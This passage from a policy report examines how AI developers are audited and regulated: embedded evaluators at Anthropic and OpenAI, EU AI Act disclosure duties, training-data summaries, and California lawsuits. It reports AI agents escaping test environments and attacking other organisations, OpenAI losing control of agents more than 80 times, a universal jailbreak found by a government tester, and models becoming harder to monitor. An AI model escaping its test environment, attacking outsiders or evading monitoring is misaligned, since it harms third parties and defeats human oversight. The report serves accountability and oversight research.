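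The investigators could at least check the AI agents' analysis against the original messages. Neither METR's listing nor Mother Jones' account mentions any analysis of the agents' activations. Logs were probably better evidence than activations of which agents took part and what they did. It would be much harder to tell from text alone whether the agents understood that their target was a real company.

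### What government testers could verify

Government institutes have also had better access than the public, under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For tests of biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, internal policy documents and versions of its models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. By OpenAI's count, AISI's work led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

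AISI's evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.5, shows how an audit can end too early. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, which would have given users access to the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

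The jailbreak was a behavioural finding that required no theory of what happened inside the model. A tester with a working attack can demonstrate it to the developer, who can reproduce it. Proving that a repair works is much harder, because the tester has to try many other attacks on the exact version that users will get. AISI could confirm that the flaw existed but not that the repair worked. The public has to rely on OpenAI's statements about the repair, including its account of what the other testers found.

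Statistical checks could help with part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to develop a signature of the model they tested, so they can check from outside whether the company deployed the same one. This would reveal a substitution, but the auditors would still have to repeat their tests whenever the company changed the safeguards.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

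Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Gray Swan, for example, sells services to the developers it ranks. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing compensation, although it accepts free access and tokens, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies instead on donors, who made about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

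An auditor that refuses fees still depends on the developer for permission to see anything that isn't public. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it labels 12 as partnerships and three as done without company involvement. Those three all concern open-weight models, from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family. An auditor has some reason to stay on good terms with a company that can shut it out, as METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report confirms.

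Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and from AAL-3 upwards someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. This last idea would help most with secrecy, because refusing access would count against the company, but it would work only if auditors did not depend on the company's goodwill.

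Confidentiality terms can also affect what auditors learn from staff. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who saw the firings will probably tell an auditor less, and auditors often learn from interviews which records to ask for.

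Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, and a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several competing developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. This risk is a reason to make auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment, but a poor reason to withhold evidence from them.

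### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge and promised evaluators "employee-like access". By early December, both companies had named evaluators, but the terms they set were very different.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and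 details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

The exception for architecture could matter if Anthropic built a looped transformer, whose chain of thought may reveal less of its computation. Anthropic could ask METR to leave out the looped design, though METR could presumably still warn readers in general terms that the chain of thought was less reliable.

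METR's arrangement is the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval but receive less information. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the top level to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because banks, unlike Anthropic, can't ask their inspectors to leave.

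Anthropic's other choice is harder to defend. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the most thorough audits would cost a small part of that, so the harder problem is finding someone other than the company to pay.

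OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
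| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are substantial investigations. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI will give some assessors training data, monitoring records and unreleased models, which outsiders could not otherwise see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord,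 a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

But assessors still have less access than employees. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, though this helps only assessors who already know whom to ask for. It adds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

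Apollo's publication terms contain a useful compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Otherwise, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

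Of the four engagements, only Goodfire's is built around interpretability. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, which no outsider could do from the published product. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the main purpose is to help OpenAI find and fix problems. thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire therefore has the best view of the models' internals of the four assessors, but the weakest role as a check on the company. Its tools might well be more useful to OpenAI's engineers, who can confirm a suspicion in the training data, than to an auditor who has to defend a finding in public.

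thezvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking that would mostly require decision records and interviews, which is ordinary audit work. A developer that granted full access to its activations but not to its release decisions would leave this question unanswered.

### Research without an invitation

Invited auditors work under a contract that permits their tests, but a researcher who probes a commercial model on her own initiative has no such permission. If her tests break the product's terms of use, the company could close her account, and she might face a lawsuit. This could happen even if both are acting in good faith, because the company might mistake her for an attacker.

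A safe harbour is a promise by a legislature or a company that researchers who follow certain rules won't face such consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers adopt targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, on the condition that researchers follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody would be responsible for harm that the research caused.

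How much a safe harbour helps would depend on who qualifies. If it covered only accredited auditors, it would mostly protect people who can already negotiate a contract. A broader version could cover anyone who tests only through their own accounts, avoids other people's data and reports dangerous findings privately before publishing. These researchers would not get raw chains of thought or activations, but they could choose their own questions and publish the answers without asking the developer.

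## What the law makes developers disclose, and what regulators can demand

Regulators in the European Union can now fine a developer that refuses to disclose how it trained a model, whereas researchers can only ask for that information and auditors can only negotiate for it. The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose AI models (its term for foundation models) in the EU, wherever the developers are based. According to Wan and colleagues, the Act's transparency requirements drew on the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the United States, most of the comparable rules come from individual states.

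### Duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, lists four things every developer must produce, with an exception for some open models:

| What the developer must produce | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
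| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The article names no recipient |
| A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | Everyone |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The technical documentation is the most revealing item on the list. An annex to the Act requires it to cover at least the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, the amount of computation, and the known or estimated energy use. Developers scored poorly on several of these subjects in the transparency index. The AI Office can therefore obtain from OpenAI or Anthropic much of what neither will publish, but it has to keep trade secrets confidential, so newspapers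 and researchers don't benefit directly.

Developers must give companies that build on a model enough information to understand it and meet their own duties under the Act. Developers can still protect trade secrets, so there may be disputes about how much information is enough.

A developer doesn't have to produce the first two items if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times IBM's figure for Granite 3.0 8B. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for these models, including notifying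 the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves much of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign it have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, who have studied training summaries, note that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and declined the one on transparency.

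The transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks whether each item is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies building on the model. Signatories keep old versions for ten years, so a regulator who investigates a model long after its release can see what the developer wrote at the time.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, which resembles a system card but has to justify the decision to release the model. The report describes the risks the developer considered, the tests and safeguards it used, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes sample test inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. Signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders will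 mostly still depend on system cards.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. This should reduce what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, at least within one company, because the AI Office can look up who was supposed to deal with a missing test result.

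### Requests, evaluations and fines

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how enforcement can escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide documents and any other information needed to show compliance. If this information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

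To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Source code is less useful here than for ordinary software because it would show how the developer's programs train and run the model, and perhaps how they filter data, but not what the model has learned, which is stored in the weights. The phrase "technical means" may also cover weights and activations, though a developer would very likely contest a demand for them.

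The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusing to answer, while the transparency index has no such penalty.

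The threat of punishment doesn't uncover false answers by itself, however. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports on an open letter from campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The Commission could, for example, ask for the training logs behind figures like IBM's.

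### From August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) both give 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers and he quotes the title of the requests.

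One set of the Commission's requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the requests an investigation, although the only formal step it describes is a request for information.

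The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, after their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Sanctions for incomplete reports can't fix another problem she raised, that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing.

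Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI announced such a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra but did not state a limit. A regulator can now ask for that limit, though it may not be able to publish the answer.

Many of these incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. It would also leave the AI Office with no powers over a test until the model had already affected the market outside it.

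By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a formal evaluation of a model. The November open letter urged it to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

### What the training summary asks for

The training summary is the best test so far of whether a legal duty produces useful information, because anyone can read the results. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what developers must publish. The template has three parts:

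1. **General information** covers the developer, the model, the types of data and their approximate size.
2. **Data sources** covers public datasets, private datasets, pages crawled from the web, data from users, synthetic data and anything else.
3. **Data processing** covers how the developer respected copyright holders' reservations and removed illegal content.

The answers can be coarse. Developers report the size of their text data in one of three bands, and the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The template asks for less detail on licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For crawled pages, developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. Large developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

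This list could help a newspaper find out whether a developer had crawled its site. But a developer that gets its web pages from Common Crawl can list Common Crawl as a public dataset, and the newspaper then has to work out which pages were in it.

### How five summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, called metrics, grouped into six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

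An evaluator scores each question 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. With invented weights, a half-answered question of weight 3 and a fully answered one of weight 1 would together score 2.5 out of 4 points, or 62.5%. Questions that don't apply to a model are not counted against it, but optional ones count toward the score to reward developers who answer them.

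The researchers searched developers' websites and model repositories in January 2026 and found only four public summaries. They also scored a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
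| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question. Bielik's summary lost points because it referred readers to other documents for its list of public datasets.

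The gap between Microsoft and the others is convincing, but the smaller differences are less so. The researchers write that a summary's overall score is the average of its section scores, but the published numbers don't match. Averaging the five usefulness scores for SmolLM3's sections gives about 70% instead of 86%, and the same calculation raises Bielik from 71% to 83%, which would reverse their order. The researchers may have weighted the sections in a way they don't describe. The second evaluator also checked the first one's work instead of scoring independently, so the reported lack of disagreements isn't evidence that the scoring is reliable.

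A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a summary contains much information. Bria AI got full marks in most sections because it states that it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. One dimension is called correctness, but the evaluators worked from the documents and, like the scorers of the transparency index, couldn't compare a summary with the data it describes.

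### Large developers before and after enforcement

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In March, they repeated in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that no leading developer had published one, naming OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Small teams had published summaries by then, so difficulty is a weak excuse for companies with large legal departments. They more likely saw little reason to hurry while nobody could fine them.

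The deadline depends on when a developer put a model on the EU market:

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Models released from this date need a summary |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duty |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 need a summary too |

The Times sued OpenAI in 2023, so a summary for the models it originally complained about isn't due until August 2027.

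Publication picked up around the start of enforcement. The researchers' institute, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which it had graded 64. All six of the large developers had published something:

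| Developer | Example | Transparency | Usefulness | Models whose required summary the lab couldn't find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |

The lab lists 46 models as missing a summary, but calls this analysis preliminary. Some summaries may exist somewhere it didn't look, and one summary can legally cover closely related models.

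The lab's list of missing summaries includes four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's models, although IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 transparency index. A company can evidently disclose a lot to an index that gives it public credit and still not publish a document the law requires, or at least not where people can find it. Meta scored only 31 in the index but has no missing summaries on the lab's list. A regulator who used index scores to decide which companies to investigate would have started with the wrong ones.

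The usefulness grades are low because the summaries omit facts a copyright holder would act on. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some also withheld the names of their crawlers, which a website owner needs in order to block them. Others used vague wording. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it filtered anything.

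Because of these omissions, readers can't tell from the summaries whether a developer trained on a particular newspaper. The AI Office could ask for the missing domains and versions, and has good grounds to do so where the template requires them.

Orr (2026) argues more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that even a good list of datasets does not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning by which a company selects and shapes its data. This is a fair criticism where bias or safety is concerned, since two developers could filter the same crawl very differently. For a copyright holder, a complete list would still be a large improvement.

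### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013 is the closest American equivalent to the EU's training summary. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn from the summary which dataset to search, but that the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. xAI is challenging the law in court.

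California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send the office summaries of risks from models they use internally.

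Unlike the transparency index, SB 53 gives a company's published promises legal weight. A company can still weaken its framework, as several have done with their pledges to pause, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make a materially false statement about whether it follows the framework. The state has no routine way to check such statements, so it depends largely on the company's own reports and on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report serious dangers. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can.

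New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside auditors to check developers' claims from 2028. Two California bills address who would do this kind of work. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to accept scrutiny, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An audit requirement would be much less useful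 without some such control over the auditors.

| Law | What developers disclose | To whom | Who can check it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | Design, data, computation, test results | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office, by request or by evaluating the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Types and sources of training data | The public | AI Office; outsiders can check only the form | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
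| California AB 2013 | Summary of datasets | The public | The law assigns nobody | None in the law itself |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | Oversight office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

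A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, so the American penalties probably deter less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit. A fine of 3% of turnover, however, would be significant even for Google.

### A right to an explanation, but of what?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

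Suppose an employer uses a language model to rate CVs and rejects an applicant. Under Article 86, she would ask the employer for an explanation, not the model's developer. The employer might answer that the system rated her 40 out of 100, that only people who scored above 60 were interviewed, and that she lacked a required qualification. That could well satisfy the article, although nobody has looked inside the model. If the employer took the point about the qualification from the model's own explanation, it may not be why she got a low rating, and the article doesn't prescribe a test of whether such an explanation reflects how the model produced the rating.

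The right will probably have little effect for now, because the Act's main duties for this group of high-risk systems start only in December 2027. According to Uuk, some organisations that use these systems must also begin assessing the effects on fundamental rights then.

When a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by automated means, European data protection law already lets that person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about a mobile phone company that had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula wouldn't suffice as an explanation. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed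 the result might be enough.

Changing one detail in a prompt and comparing the answers gives the same kind of evidence, and an ordinary person can understand it. But a full attribution graph would probably fail the court's test, as a complex formula would, even if every edge in it were correct.

Nothing in the AI Act, its Code of Practice, AB 2013, SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires a developer to explain a model's internal computation. The closest wording is in the AI Act's annex on technical documentation, which requires developers to state what a model is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of its different parameters. Read literally, the second requirement would be impossible to meet for a model with 70 billion parameters, so developers will presumably give a general description of the design.

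Signatories to the Code give some independent evaluators access to a model's chains of thought, where they exist, when monitoring the model after release. The Code also mentions methods for making a model's reasoning transparent as an example of a safeguard, but developers can choose others. A developer that switched to a design with little readable reasoning would have to account for any added risk in its Model Report, but wouldn't automatically break the Code.

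A stricter duty that required developers to explain their models' computation would be hard to enforce at present. Developers could submit attribution graphs or written descriptions of activations, but the AI Office would have no established way to tell whether a plausible explanation was true. It would do better to use its power to evaluate models, and let independent experts run explainability tools themselves on models and questions that the developer hasn't chosen.

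## Whether disclosure and explanation lead to consequences

A regulator that obtains a developer's documents, or an expert who traces a model's output, has only gathered evidence. Before the developer faces any consequence, someone with the power to act on that evidence has to receive it, understand it and compare it with a standard.

### From information to consequence

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, argues that rules requiring organisations to publish specific facts work when the facts fit into decisions people already make, and when the organisation notices the changed decisions and responds. Los Angeles, for example, requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. A customer sees the grade before ordering, knows that an A is better than a C, and can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

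Few AI disclosures work like this. A customer choosing a chatbot is unlikely to read its system card, and would struggle to compare it with a competitor's if she did. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to report on the same topics, with the same methods and on a regular schedule, as they do in financial reporting. They also want companies to publish all material information, meaning anything whose omission could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision.

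However, better reports wouldn't give readers any power. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that exposing a problem achieves little if nobody can make the responsible people fix it. They also warn that an organisation can hide what matters in large amounts of trivial material. Companies published new information for the 2024 transparency index, so publicity can prompt more disclosure, but disclosing more is a much smaller step than changing how a company tests its models.

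Five recent cases got different distances along this chain:

| Evidence | Standard | Who could impose a consequence | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system cards | OpenAI's own safety frameworks, binding under SB 53 | California's attorney general | No known penalty |
| OpenAI's incident reports and admissions | State law on unfair competition and public nuisance | A California court | Lawsuit filed, no known ruling |
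| OpenAI's board appointments and safety staffing | Its 2025 agreement with the attorney general | California's attorney general | One independent director added |
| OpenAI's email about a breached Medicare portal | No specific duty to report | Australia's parliament and government | Apology, reviews and planned legislation |
| Anthropic's records of downloading books | Copyright law | A federal court | $1.5 billion settlement |

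### The Midas Project and OpenAI's frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. About six weeks after the law took effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule.

OpenAI treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High risk in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*). It was the first OpenAI launch to get that rating. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with this rating needs safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

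OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

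Both sides were reading the same public documents, so more disclosure of the same kind wouldn't have settled the dispute. They needed someone other than OpenAI to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar approach would make sense here, since a developer could otherwise escape SB 53 by drafting its framework carelessly. But only the attorney general can bring an SB 53 case, and his office would not say whether it was investigating.

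The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, required less interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not mention any tiers.

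OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said its approach was based on the Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra's cyber capabilities Critical, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That doesn't answer the whole complaint, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but it could easily have said so if it had.

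### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office had announced a formal investigation in September. It then announced a subpoena, an order to hand over information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The subpoena produced much less than the state wanted. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office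 several times.

The suit's first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project had made a similar allegation, but no public evidence shows that its work prompted the suit.

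California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change its practices, either of which would probably hurt the company more than the penalties.

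A lawsuit can also produce information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might lead to a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

### A report card on a promise

Bonta already had a separate agreement with OpenAI, under which he let the company restructure in October 2025 on certain conditions. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". A year later, critics of the company graded its compliance in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

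One condition required the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, to add a director who isn't on the business's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September, the month before the deadline. Two of its 11 directors are now independent in this sense. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, which seems fair. OpenAI could reply that it did what it agreed to do, and that the attorney general should have negotiated for an independent majority if he wanted one.

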